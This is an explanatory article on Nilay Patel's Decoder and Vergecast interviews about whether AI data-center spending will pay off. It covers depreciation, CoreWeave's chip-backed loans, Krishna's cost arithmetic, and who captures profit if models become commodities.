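# Nilay Patel on the economics of AI and whether the spending will pay off

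## Who Nilay Patel is and what he asks about AI's finances

Nilay Patel is an American journalist who runs the technology news site The Verge and hosts *Decoder*, a podcast on which he interviews chief executives and policymakers. Patel, who has a law degree, joined the gadget site Engadget in 2008 and left with several colleagues in 2011 to start The Verge, where he has been editor-in-chief since 2014. *Decoder* began in 2020, and The Verge (2026) has announced a book based on it for May 2027. He also co-hosts *The Vergecast*, the site's technology talk show.

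On both shows he keeps asking who will pay companies back for the enormous sums they are spending on AI data centers. He thinks the AI boom looks like a bubble and will pop. He also thinks the bets made in the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s eventually proved correct, so he doesn't mean that AI is useless when he calls it a bubble.

### How he interviews

*Decoder* publishes a long interview on Mondays and an explainer on Thursdays, mostly with a reporter or another specialist. In *‘All chaos and panic’*, the show's senior producers, Cox and Statt (2025), put that year's output at nearly 100 episodes. Patel asks every guest how the company is organized and how he or she makes decisions. A chief executive who has to say which division runs the AI work and who approves its budget also reveals which part of the company bears the costs and who will answer for them if the revenue doesn't arrive.

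The length of Patel's interviews also helps. An executive can get through a five-minute television slot on one prepared line about "investing for the long term", but that is much harder over the hour and a quarter that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, spent with Patel in June 2026. Some guests also return. In the notes to The Verge's *Decoder with Nilay Patel* (2026), Patel calls his May 2026 conversation with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the fifth in an annual series. It takes years to learn whether a data center pays off, so hearing the same person explain the same investment several years running is more useful than any single quotation.

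An interviewer can't audit a guest's company. The guest chooses which numbers to disclose, usually has a share price or a funding round to protect, and can decline to give a profit margin. Patel, for example, wrote an essay in October 2022 predicting that buying Twitter would be a disaster for Elon Musk. He could not check that prediction against hard figures until 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which by then owned the renamed X, filed to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its finances. In *Elon Musk is steamrolling Wall Street to become a trillionaire* (2026), Patel reports that X's revenue had fallen below 40 percent of what Twitter took in before the purchase.

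Patel was right about the business but much less right about its owner. His guest on that episode, the *New York Times* reporter Ryan Mac, pointed out that Musk's fortune had grown from around $300 billion to between $600 billion and $800 billion over the same years, partly because Musk merged X into his AI company, xAI, and then merged both into SpaceX. This is an awkward precedent for anyone forecasting a crash, because it shows that a business can do badly while the people who financed it do very well, at least as long as new investors keep turning up.

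Patel did not host every *Decoder* episode about the AI bubble. Alex Heath conducted the September 2025 interview with Bret Taylor, who runs the AI company Sierra and chairs OpenAI's board. Heath says in *why the AI bubble feels like the dotcom boom* that he was filling in while Patel was on parental leave.

### Where the money goes

Taylor's company, Sierra, is a good example of how money moves through the AI industry. It sells AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Its agents answer phone calls for companies such as the radio service SiriusXM. Tracing one of those calls back to its source introduces most of the terms used in the argument about an AI bubble.

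At the far end are investors and lenders, who put up the money for data centers. A company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power plants and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex. Much of it goes to GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. Companies often commit the money well before they know what they'll get for it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described deciding to write a check of "$100 billion, $200 billion" for a model nobody had seen yet in *Muse Wonder*, on the interview podcast Cheeky Pint (2026). He recalled asking his AI chief, "are you sure this is going to work?"

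Accountants spread capex over the years an asset stays useful, and each year's share, called depreciation, reduces that year's profit. Suppose a company buys $5 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years. It then books a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chips turn out to be worth running for only three years, the yearly cost is nearly $1.7 billion, and sales that looked high enough no longer cover it, even though the product and its customers haven't changed.

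The model company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, comes next. It owns or rents the data center, where it trains a model and then runs it to answer requests, which the industry calls inference. Companies measure and usually price this work in tokens, units of text of about a word or less. Inference makes AI a different business from ordinary software. Selling one more copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, but each answer from a model uses chip time and electricity, so a company that charges too little loses more money the more people use its product.

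Sierra builds on existing models, which it adjusts. Taylor told Heath that it never trains one from scratch because a company like his would probably not earn a meaningful return on the expense. Sierra charges SiriusXM and its other clients for each case that its AI agent settles without help, and nothing if the agent has to hand the caller to a person. Clients accept these terms because calls answered by people are expensive. Taylor puts the cost of such a call at roughly $10 to $20 and says that language models cut it by one or two orders of magnitude, which works out to between ten cents and two dollars. Taylor has an interest in making the product look good, but his company is paid only when it works, which gives him some reason to keep the figures honest.

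The person on the phone is last in the chain and pays nothing for the call, but does pay for the radio subscription. That money goes to SiriusXM, then Sierra, then the model company, then the owner of the data center, and finally the lenders. Everyone along the way has to take in more than they pay out, or find an investor to make up the difference. Investors' money makes the boom hard to judge from outside, because a start-up that spends it on tokens gives the model company real revenue, which looks exactly like revenue from a satisfied customer until the start-up runs out of cash.

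Competition can also break the link. When sellers offer nearly identical products, known as commodities, buyers choose mainly on price and sellers rarely earn much above their costs. Taylor says that connecting a chatbot to a company's help pages, which is part of his own trade, is "kind of a commodity at this point" and would take most engineers a weekend.

### "Pretty sure" it will pop

Economists usually define a bubble by prices. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a period when assets cost far more than their long-term fundamentals justify. Patel and his guests use the word a little more loosely, to mean investment that far exceeds the returns it can earn and ends in large losses. The looser sense suits AI better because much of the money has gone into buildings and chips that don't trade on an exchange, and losses would appear in the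 builders' and lenders' accounts.

In December 2025 Patel said that AI has the hallmarks of a bubble and that he is "pretty sure" it will pop. He cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as agreeing with him. Altman made his remark at a nervous moment in August 2025. Heath recounts in MIT Technology Review's *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop* that a month earlier an MIT study had claimed that 95 percent of organizations investing in generative AI were getting "zero return", and that technology stocks had briefly plunged. The study was more nuanced than its headlines.

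Altman's agreement carries some weight because he raises money from investors and has every reason to keep them calm. But Patel's point is about the whole boom, and Altman can accept nearly all of it without conceding anything about OpenAI. A chief executive can believe that investors are overpaying for AI companies in general and still believe that his own will survive, and a shakeout that removes his competitors would do him no harm.

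Patel's position rests mainly on the dot-com comparison, which supports both optimism about the technology and doubt about the investments. Investors in the late 1990s lost fortunes on companies that sold groceries, pet food and network capacity over the internet. People now buy all of those things online, so the investors were roughly right about the future but badly wrong about timing and prices. A person can therefore use AI every day, expect it to change whole industries, and still think that whoever lent money for a particular data center in 2025 won't get it back. IBM's Arvind Krishna told Patel in Decoder's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans* (2025) that there is no bubble, but his view is closer to Patel's than that suggests, because he also compared the spending to the fiber-optic boom and allowed that some of the debt may not earn a return.

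The weakness of "pretty sure it will pop" is that it has no date or size. A fall in share prices in 2027 would fit it, and so would a string of bankruptcies in 2031. A journalist can reasonably say it, but it doesn't much help an investor decide when to sell.

### How the questions changed

Patel's early questions about AI money concerned publishing. In July 2024 he interviewed Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, about the magazine's decision to license its articles to OpenAI. In a passage that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) includes in his running file of Patel quotations, Thompson argued that such deals set a market price for training material, which would help other publishers make their own deals and help *The New York Times* in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The issue was what AI companies owed to the people whose work they had used, not whether the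 companies could afford to pay.

By late 2025 the economics of AI had become the main problem. Patel published an episode called *The company at the heart of the AI bubble*, about a data center business backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, and the Krishna interview followed on December 1. In an April 2026 episode with Hayden Field, The Verge's AI reporter, he asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic could become profitable before their capital ran out.

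In the SpaceX episode that June, Patel discussed a wider group of people who stand to lose money. SpaceX, which included xAI, was about to list at nearly $2 trillion, and index funds would have to own it because they automatically buy every company in a market index. "Basically all of us are going to end up invested in SpaceX," Patel told Mac. The losers in the dot-com story had chosen to buy the stock, but these savers would own SpaceX through their funds, and those who dislike the idea can't easily take their money out. They would also have little influence as shareholders, because Musk's special shares give him about 85 percent of the votes.

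Patel's focus hasn't shifted steadily in one direction. When Suleyman returned in September 2026 for The Verge's *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, the interview was about safety and whether the industry should slow down, because those topics were in the news.

That same month Patel explained why he had started delivering essays straight to camera. He had done so in April, in a solo episode on "software brain", his term for the habit of seeing the world as databases and algorithms to automate. Ten years ago these essays would have been columns. "You can't just write a column and expect to have an impact," he said in the excerpt published by Roush (2026) in *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast*. He still thinks of himself as a writer, and he wants to combine what he hears in interviews into ideas that an audience can argue with.

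He explained the timing by saying that the excitement about AI comes from how good it is at writing software, and that the hype was ignoring "the lack of verifiability in every domain except software". A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a marketing plan or a legal brief. If AI is worth its cost mostly where a machine can check the answers, then forecasts that extend its success in coding to the whole economy are too high. But Patel conceded that the line between software and everything else was "getting a little blurry now". This argument for a bubble weakens if that line keeps blurring.

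He conceded less on *The Vergecast* that November, just after the US midterm elections. "All these companies are spending more than they're making on these products," he said, in the passage Willison posted on November 6. "The costs are too high. The benefits are not real." He doesn't use the word "bubble" in the passage. As examples of the costs, he talks about people who have to listen to a data center whining behind their houses, and about chief executives courting the White House in order to impose that on them. These costs have little to do with shareholders, so his complaint would stand even if investors all got their money back.

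He also said that "agents aren't real", which is an overstatement and is hard to reconcile with what he had said about software in September. Taylor had described agents on Sierra's platform that refinance a home from start to finish with no employee involved, and that judge a warranty claim from a photograph and ship the replacement.

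## Can the data centers earn back their cost?

Patel explained his doubts about cost most fully in a Decoder interview with Arvind Krishna, the IBM chief executive, who told him there was no bubble. They spoke in the autumn of 2025, at the end of a round of quarterly results that showed capital spending soaring across the industry. Patel said the money had no "defined ROI", or return on investment. Krishna agreed that companies were committing trillions and that this didn't sound cheap, and Patel replied, "It doesn't even sound safe."

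### A thousandfold fall in cost

Krishna answered that computing won't stay this expensive. He expects three tenfold gains over about five years. The first is that chips will do ten times as much work per dollar. The second will come from new designs that compete with the GPU, and he said one from the chip company Groq already looked ten times cheaper. The third will come from software, for example by compressing models or reusing stored intermediate results. Together, the three gains would make computing a thousand times cheaper. He allowed that the industry might not get all of that in five years, but said even the square root would be about a thirtyfold gain.

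Krishna's figure for the first of the three gains is generous, because he based it on Moore's Law, which he described as a doubling every two years, and that gives a little under sixfold in five years. IBM also has a partnership with Groq. The software gain has better support. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Meta's forecast that its AI model Muse will become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta says Muse will be profitable only after this improvement, so it needs the forecast to come true.

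A bigger problem with Krishna's answer is that cheap computing helps whoever rents it but hurts whoever already owns the chips. A thirtyfold fall over five years means that prices roughly halve each year. A chip that earns $100 in its first year would then earn $50 in its second and about $6 in its fifth, for a five-year total of about $194. Owners would do somewhat better than this, because new software also lets old chips serve more requests. Long fixed-price contracts help too, until they expire.

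Patel saw a different danger, arguing that Nvidia had a reason not to release anything better than its H100 chip because so many deals used the H100 as their "unit of currency". Krishna accepted that any company that depends on a few products has such a reason, but he expected competitors to push Nvidia to improve and said he would never bet against its chief executive, Jensen Huang. By November 2025, customers could already rent Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

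Patel's two worries about chips also conflict with each other. The owners' trouble comes from Nvidia improving its products quickly, so if Nvidia held back its next generation, existing chips would keep their value longer and the loans against them would be safer.

### Fiber lasts and chips don't

Companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the 1990s than anyone then needed, and many of them went bankrupt, but the cable remained useful. Patel had recently interviewed Gary Smith, the head of the network equipment maker Ciena, whose products still get more capacity out of decades-old fiber. By contrast, Patel said, GPUs were already failing at a rate of 3 to 9 percent, and better chips would soon replace the rest: "We're just going to throw it away."

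He didn't say what period the failure rate covers. If it is yearly, between 14 and 38 percent of the chips would fail within five years. That would be expensive, but most of the chips would still be running. Competition from newer chips looks like the greater threat to their value.

Krishna blamed the failures on how hard operators run the chips. A processor built for 3 gigahertz will also run at 4, but it will break more often. A company in a hurry to train a model may accept that and have software move the work elsewhere when a chip fails. It can slow the chips down later if it wants them to last. This is a fair reply, though slowing a chip from 4 gigahertz to 3 also cuts its hourly output by about a quarter.

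Krishna also told Patel that the site's concrete, steel, networking, storage and ordinary processors would remain useful, as would the power plant, which the owner may eventually connect to the public grid. He thought Patel was remembering the fiber boom too fondly. The fiber itself may last a century, but companies had attached a lot of equipment to it and had to throw all that equipment away.

Both booms produced a mix of durable and short-lived assets, and the proportion is what matters. Krishna said that half the investment would stay useful after five years, and then that owners would discard only "a little piece". The split at Alphabet, Google's parent company, is less favorable. Fitzgerald reports that in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six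 years. The other 35 percent went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Alphabet therefore groups networking with the short-lived assets, while Krishna had included it in the half that would stay useful.

### $80 billion a gigawatt

Patel asked whether business customers alone could justify the spending. He thought the spending might not be worth it without artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Krishna estimated that it costs about $80 billion to "fill up" a data center that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. He put the industry's announced plans at about 100 gigawatts, which comes to $8 trillion. He said the companies would then need around $800 billion of profit a year "just to pay for the interest", and he saw "no way" they would get a return on that.

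The $800 billion is 10 percent of $8 trillion. Ten percent is a high interest rate for a company like Microsoft, but it is a reasonable guess at the cost of capital, the blended return that lenders and shareholders expect. At 5 percent, the companies would need $400 billion.

Krishna didn't break down the $80 billion. He said that after five years "you've got to throw it away and refill it", which suggests the figure covers only the equipment, not the building or the power supply. But his earlier remark that half the assets stay useful fits better with a price for the whole site.

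The following illustration uses the second reading, which is more favorable to the owner. It assumes that half of an $80 billion site wears out every five years, that the other half lasts indefinitely, and that investors want a 10 percent annual return. It also includes a buyer who gets the site after a bankruptcy for 30 cents on the dollar, the price Krishna suggested. It excludes the cost of electricity, staff and repairs.

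| Illustration: one gigawatt | 10 percent return on the purchase price | Replacing half the assets every five years | Needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner, pays $80 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| Later buyer, pays $24 billion | $2.4 billion | $8 billion | $10.4 billion |

The first owners of 100 gigawatts of data centers would need $1.6 trillion a year, twice Krishna's figure, because replacing worn-out equipment costs as much as paying the investors.

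The buyer's row supports Patel's point about fiber. Someone who bought a bankrupt fiber network at 30 cents on the dollar cut the yearly cost of owning the cable by 70 percent, since the cable didn't need replacing. The data center's buyer also pays 70 percent less for the site, but the income needed falls by only 35 percent because the buyer must pay full price for the next set of chips. If Krishna is right about falling costs, though, those chips will do far more work than the ones they replace.

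### "No bubble" and "no way"

Krishna answered "No" when Patel asked if AI was in a bubble, and later said there was no way to earn a return on $8 trillion. Patel then asked whether Krishna had told Sam Altman that, but didn't ask him to reconcile the two statements.

Krishna's "No" came with large exceptions. He thinks that if ten companies compete, two or three will make a lot of money and the rest won't. He expects the equity, meaning shareholders' money, to earn a return overall, but thinks some of the debt won't. This can be true of the industry even though lenders are repaid before shareholders when a single company goes bankrupt. Someone who owns shares in all ten companies may profit, because the two or three winners can grow enough to cover the other losses. A lender to all ten can't make up losses this way, because even the most successful borrower repays only the loan and the interest.

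Krishna also considers the country as a whole. Fiber investors lost fortunes, but later companies built profitable businesses on the cheap cable. He calls this self-correction "the beauty of capitalism". A bubble in Patel's sense can still leave the country with something useful. If companies built 100 gigawatts at $80 billion per gigawatt and earned what Krishna expects, the result would be a very large bubble of this kind.

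His two statements are consistent only if most of the announced gigawatts never get built, which is quite possible. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect about $730 billion of capex in 2026. Even if all of it went to AI, it would buy roughly nine gigawatts at Krishna's price. At that pace the four companies would take eleven years to reach 100 gigawatts, and would have to replace the first chips twice before they finished. They have time to stop, and Krishna's $8 trillion would come due all at once only if other builders added a great deal.

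His verdict also depends on how capable AI becomes. He gave "known technologies" a 0 to 1 percent chance of reaching AGI and described the spending as a pursuit of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is likely would expect far more revenue, and could accept all of his arithmetic but still disagree with his conclusion.

### CoreWeave and loans against chips

If the losses fall on lenders, as Krishna expects, companies that run on loans are the ones to examine. Patel had examined one of them, CoreWeave, in November 2025 with The Verge's senior reporter Liz Lopatto, in the site's *The company at the heart of the AI bubble* (2025). CoreWeave began by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and turned to AI in 2022. It is the best-known "neocloud", a company that fills data centers with GPUs and rents them out.

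CoreWeave pioneered using the chips themselves as security for loans. Reuters' *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips* reports an early deal, in August 2023, led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. Lopatto's *I looked into CoreWeave and the abyss gazed back* describes how a later one works. CoreWeave signs a long contract with a customer, in this case OpenAI. It sets up a separate subsidiary, called a special purpose vehicle, to hold the contract and the chips that will serve it. The subsidiary borrows to pay for the equipment, and the customer's payments are supposed to cover the debt. If they don't, the lenders have a claim on both the chips and the contract.

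On the show, Lopatto compared this to a business loan secured on a truck. Trucks lose value too, but lenders have decades of experience judging how fast. Nobody has that experience with GPUs, and she had found that their wear depends on where they sit, how well the operator maintains them and how heavily customers use them. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, argued that companies assumed too long a life for their chips. Patel worried that the chips might wear out before anyone found a use for them valuable enough to pay off the loans.

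CoreWeave's customers are rich but also potential rivals. Microsoft supplied 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI had signed contracts worth $22.4 billion and Meta one worth $14 billion, and all three were also building their own data centers. Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips, owns part of it, rents computing power from it and has agreed to take some of the capacity CoreWeave can't sell elsewhere. Lopatto asked how CoreWeave would compete if its customers no longer needed it. The company replied that the buildout "is not a zero sum game" and would need many providers, which she didn't think answered the question.

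CoreWeave's accounts for that quarter explain her concern. It made $51.9 million in operating income and owed $310 million in interest. It appeared to keep about 74 percent of its $1.4 billion revenue after the direct costs of providing the service, but that figure left out most of its depreciation, which CoreWeave booked under another heading. Lopatto estimated the margin at 20 percent with the $747 million of depreciation included. The lower figure is much more informative because CoreWeave mainly sells the use of chips that lose value every year.

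CoreWeave could fail even without a collapse in demand for AI. One of its loans requires it to bill or collect at least 85 percent of its projected revenue over three months, so a single large customer that stops paying could put it in default. Construction delays could also put it in default, since OpenAI may cancel if CoreWeave repeatedly delivers late. Just before the episode, a late data center forced CoreWeave to lower its revenue forecast, and its shares fell even though it had $56 billion of contracted revenue, according to Gerut (2025) in *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Lopatto that CoreWeave was borrowing to pay the interest on earlier loans.

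However, lenders have grown more confident since CoreWeave began. In the third quarter of 2025, it was paying an effective interest rate of 15 percent on the $2.3 billion loan and about 9 percent on its newest loan. In March 2026 it borrowed another $8.5 billion, this time with an investment-grade rating, which means rating agencies thought default unlikely. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) links that loan to contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion.

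This partly answers Lopatto's question about whether chips make good collateral. A lender backed by Meta's promise to pay more than twice the size of the loan has little need to know the resale value of the GPUs. The risk that the chips will be worth little when the contract ends then falls mostly on CoreWeave's shareholders. Lenders to a neocloud with weaker customers don't have that protection.

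### Full from the first day

Patel asked about fiber again in April 2026, when he interviewed Chuck Robbins, the chief executive of Cisco. Cisco makes networking equipment and was briefly the world's most valuable company during the dot-com bubble. Patel pointed out that the fiber had kept its value while sitting unused for years, and asked whether an unused data center would too. Robbins said in The Verge's *Cisco CEO Chuck Robbins wants data centers in space* that the comparison failed for another reason, because data centers "are being used day one at full capacity."

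If that is right, the AI boom differs from the fiber boom because the builders aren't simply guessing that customers will turn up someday. But a full data center can still lose money. CoreWeave had trouble building fast enough for its customers and still couldn't cover its interest. Use also doesn't show whether the money comes from customers or investors.

Robbins has a stake in the buildout too. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Cisco had raised its target for AI orders that fiscal year from $5 billion to $9 billion. But Cisco had also declined to do business with some neoclouds after looking at their finances, a caution it learned from the customer financing it did around 2000.

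In his introduction, Patel says that Robbins calls AI a bubble "very directly". Robbins is more evasive in the published answers, where he accepts much of what Patel means by a bubble but doesn't adopt the word. He asked whether the dot-com boom had really gone bust or whether "the winners emerged", and he expected the same to happen with AI. When Patel asked what would happen if the bubble popped, Robbins predicted "lost, misplaced capital" and companies closing.

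### Capex and depreciation in 2026

Six months later, the largest companies' results supported Robbins's view of demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

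Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also increased their capital spending in that quarter to over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Amazon's 2026 plan is the largest, at $220 billion. The 2026 total is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

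These companies used to pay for such investments easily out of their profits, but they now have much less cash to spare. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. It was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that it might be "more convenient" to spread the investment over 25 years, but that Amazon would miss the opportunity if it waited and "we can fund this plan".

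Free cash flow exaggerates the problem in a boom because it counts the whole price of a data center at once. Profit can understate it because profit depends on how long the company expects its equipment to last. Alphabet puts 65 percent of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking. If all four companies divided their $730 billion the same way, depreciation on that equipment would be about $79 billion a year over Alphabet's six years, or $95 billion over the five that Krishna used. If the equipment were worth running for only three years, depreciation would be $158 billion a year. These figures cover only the purchases of 2026.

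Alphabet's six-year figure is an accounting estimate, so it can't settle the dispute with Burry. The chips that CoreWeave pledged for its August 2023 loan won't be six years old until about 2029.

Luria worried less about the giants than about CoreWeave because the giants could stop building for a couple of years and let their other businesses use the spare capacity. They have since made such a pause harder. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't yet begun and other obligations.

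## Who keeps the profit if models become interchangeable?

Even if customers eventually pay enough to cover the data centers, the profit may go to someone other than the companies that built them. Patel's questions suggest two ways this could happen. Models could become commodities, so that competition pushes the price of an answer down toward the cost of inference. Or a few companies could control how customers reach AI products and charge everyone else fees for access, which Patel calls rent. Apple and Google did this on smartphones, where they took up to 30 percent of what apps sold through their stores.

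Suppose a small business pays $100 for a batch of AI-made designs. Running the model costs $40, and the company that makes the design app spends another $20 on staff and support. That leaves $40 of profit, and who keeps it depends on who has the power to set prices.

| Illustration: a $100 sale | Model company keeps | App maker keeps | Platform owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models, sold to the app maker for $42 | $2 | $38 | $0 |
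| The same, but a platform takes 30 percent of the sale | $2 | $8 | $30 |
| One model is clearly the best and sells for $70 | $30 | $10 | $0 |

The model company still has to pay for training out of its share, which takes fifteen times as many sales at $2 a sale as at $30. The app maker could also lose some of its $38. If rival apps are just as good, competition will bring down the $100 price and the small business will keep the difference. A platform owner that also makes the model would keep $32 of the $40.

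### Why the price might fall to cost

*Up the Stack*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur, bases its case for commodity models on a standard result in economics called the Bertrand paradox. If two companies sell the same thing and each can make it for $40, the one that charges $59 takes every customer from the one that charges $60. Its rival then charges $58, and so on until both charge $40. Narayanan and Kapur think AI fits this theory unusually well because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform alike and cost similar amounts to run, and customers can use routing software to send a request to any of them. The result is especially bad for companies with large fixed costs, because a price of $40 covers running the model but leaves nothing for training it.

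Prices haven't fallen that far. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans cites widespread reports that inference earns a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent, after server depreciation but before training costs. The last row of the table implies 43 percent. But computing power was scarce when Evans wrote in July 2026, and a company can't win every customer by cutting its price if it has no spare chips to serve them. He expects models to drift toward low-margin infrastructure as the shortage eases, unless something changes that nobody can see yet. Narayanan and Kapur report that the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks scarcity will keep margins high.

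Krishna took a more unusual view in Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI* (2026), predicting that models would become commodities within one to three years and that token prices would rise. Both could happen, since a commodity such as oil can be expensive. But a commodity seller can't charge much more than its rivals, so prices could rise because every company's costs went up, or because they all stopped selling at a loss, without leaving any one company much profit.

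Narayanan and Kapur also argue that the industry can't make up for thin margins with volume. They estimate that recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years, at a net margin of 5 percent, would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. This overstates the problem because it counts the cost of data centers twice. Net profit is what remains after depreciation, so a company with any net profit is already recovering that cost.

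Evans's comparison with mobile networks is more persuasive. Data traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years. The operators now take in about $1 trillion a year and spend $200 billion of it on equipment, but their share prices have stayed flat because companies further from the network captured the value. Apple and Google were among them, so smartphones produced both outcomes Patel asks about, one for the networks and the other for the app stores.

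### Krishna on app stores

In a 2025 interview with Krishna, Patel brought up app stores and described OpenAI and Google as building new points of control. Krishna replied that nobody knows yet who the winners will be. He called the fees a margin and expected customers to switch within three to five years if a leader slowed down.

Whether such a fee is an ordinary margin or a rent depends on how easily people can leave. For most of the App Store's history, a developer who objected to Apple's commission had no other practical way to sell an app to iPhone owners, and an owner who objected had to buy a different phone and replace their apps. Krishna assumes AI customers will be able to switch more easily. That's true of a company that sends text to a model and gets text back, but much less true of one whose documents, permissions and daily routines depend on one supplier's product.

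His forecast also depends on the leader slowing down. Otherwise, it could keep collecting its fees. Even a leader that slows down would have three to five years to collect them, about as long as Krishna expects a set of chips to last.

### Canva, a company that buys models

In April 2026 Patel put these questions to Melanie Perkins, the founder and chief executive of Canva, which is a customer of the AI labs. Canva is an online design tool with about 250 million monthly users and $4 billion in annualized revenue. It had just announced Canva AI 2.0, an agent that can build a presentation from a written request and pull in material from the user's email and Slack messages. Patel thought the interface alone "makes you want to use it a lot". Heavy use is good for Canva, but it also increases what the company pays for tokens.

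In The Verge's *Canva’s CEO on its big pivot to AI enterprise software*, Patel asked Perkins who supplied Canva's models and whether it would show users a token meter, as Anthropic does in its chatbot Claude. Perkins said Canva has a 100-person research team that builds models for design, where good technology didn't exist. One of these models splits a finished image into editable layers, and people used it eight million times in its first four weeks. For other work, Canva uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Patel recalled that OpenAI had been Canva's supplier two years earlier.

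Adding suppliers gives Canva some bargaining power, and a buyer would do the same if models were becoming interchangeable. But Perkins said Canva always takes "the best model for the best task", which suggests the models still differ enough for the choice to matter.

She didn't give a yes or no answer to the question about a meter. Canva gives its users credits, with a limited number on the free plan and increasingly more on the professional, business and enterprise plans. The first million users of the new product were also getting a free pass worth $100 a month. Together, the passes would be worth $100 million a month, compared with total revenue of about $333 million. Canva's real cost could be far lower or higher, depending on how much people used them.

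Patel then said the big companies were subsidizing every token and would eventually want "a penny of profit" on each one. Perkins answered that Canva's own models had lowered its costs and that the price of a query to a language model had fallen 50-fold in three years. The margins Evans cites suggest that not every token is subsidized, though companies may be subsidizing heavy users on flat-rate subscriptions.

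She didn't say what a typical task costs Canva, how much of the work its own models do, or what users will pay if outside suppliers raise their prices. When Patel asked whether Canva was competing for GPUs or training on someone else's cloud, she talked about the research team. The 50-fold fall doesn't show what a task costs either, because an agent may send a model dozens of queries to finish one presentation.

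Four months later, Canva cut its expected revenue growth by a third, to 20 percent, because the new features had cost so much that it slowed their release, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI was supposed to power Canva’s next act*. Perkins told Osmonbekov that demand had "significantly exceeded" expectations and that Canva had since reduced its cost per task by nearly 90 percent. At Figma, a rival design company, free cash flow fell from 27 percent of revenue to 14 percent in one quarter. App makers may keep most of the profit once models are cheap, but in 2026 Canva and Figma were giving up growth or cash to pay for inference.

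Patel also raised a threat to Canva from Meta, which wants businesses to tell it what results they need and let its AI make the advertisements. He argued that Meta could charge less than Canva because Canva has to pay a model supplier's margin and then add its own. Perkins replied that businesses advertise in many places and want one tool for all of them. She added that Meta has every reason to accept advertisements made elsewhere, because a shortage of good ones limits what companies spend on Meta. When Patel pressed her on what would happen if Meta both charged less and favored advertisements made with its own tools, she said, "Let's check back in a few years."

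Patel's argument about price holds only if models stay expensive. In the table, an app maker that owned its model would save $30 a sale when the best model sells for $70, but only $2 when models are interchangeable. His point about favoritism doesn't depend on the price of models. He said many social media managers believe that Instagram promotes videos more if they pass through its own editing app. He wasn't sure they were right, but a company that controls who sees an advertisement could steer customers to its tools even if Canva's were cheaper.

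Canva also works as a plug-in inside other companies' chatbots, and Patel asked who would then own the customer. Several chief executives had told him that software companies may start charging one another for access to their data. Perkins thought it was too early to say and hoped "the customer wins".

### Microsoft builds its own

Microsoft is in a much stronger position than Canva, and it still decided that it couldn't rely on buying models. In June 2026 Patel reminded Suleyman of a message from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that came out in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. As Patel quoted it, Nadella wrote, "I don't want to be Intel and have OpenAI be Microsoft." Intel made the processors for most Windows computers, but people bought the computers to run Windows. Patel took Nadella to mean that OpenAI could end up with the customers and the profit, then replace Microsoft's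 cloud with another supplier's.

In The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman said a new contract in October 2025 had freed Microsoft to pursue the most advanced models independently while still licensing OpenAI's. He described OpenAI as moving the other way, from research into consumer products, corporate sales, data centers and chips. He said Microsoft could not be "structurally dependent on a third party" forever for what he expects to be the most valuable technology of all time.

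Microsoft had just released seven models. Suleyman said its main reasoning model roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on benchmarks, though Microsoft hadn't yet used it at scale. He told Semafor that his team had taken six months to match "what was state of the art just a few months ago". That supports the view that models are becoming commodities, at least among companies that can afford to try. Evans makes the same point about Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies had both returned to the leaderboards within six months.

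But Suleyman also said that OpenAI's models power most of what Microsoft does, and that Microsoft buys Anthropic's where they are ahead. He would have less reason to spend heavily on making models if he thought they would soon be a cheap commodity. He defended the investment partly on the grounds that Microsoft can lower costs by designing its chips and models together. He said its Maia 200 chip is 30 percent cheaper than Nvidia's GB200, and that the new model gets 1.4 times the performance per watt on top of that. He didn't say how much the models had cost to train.

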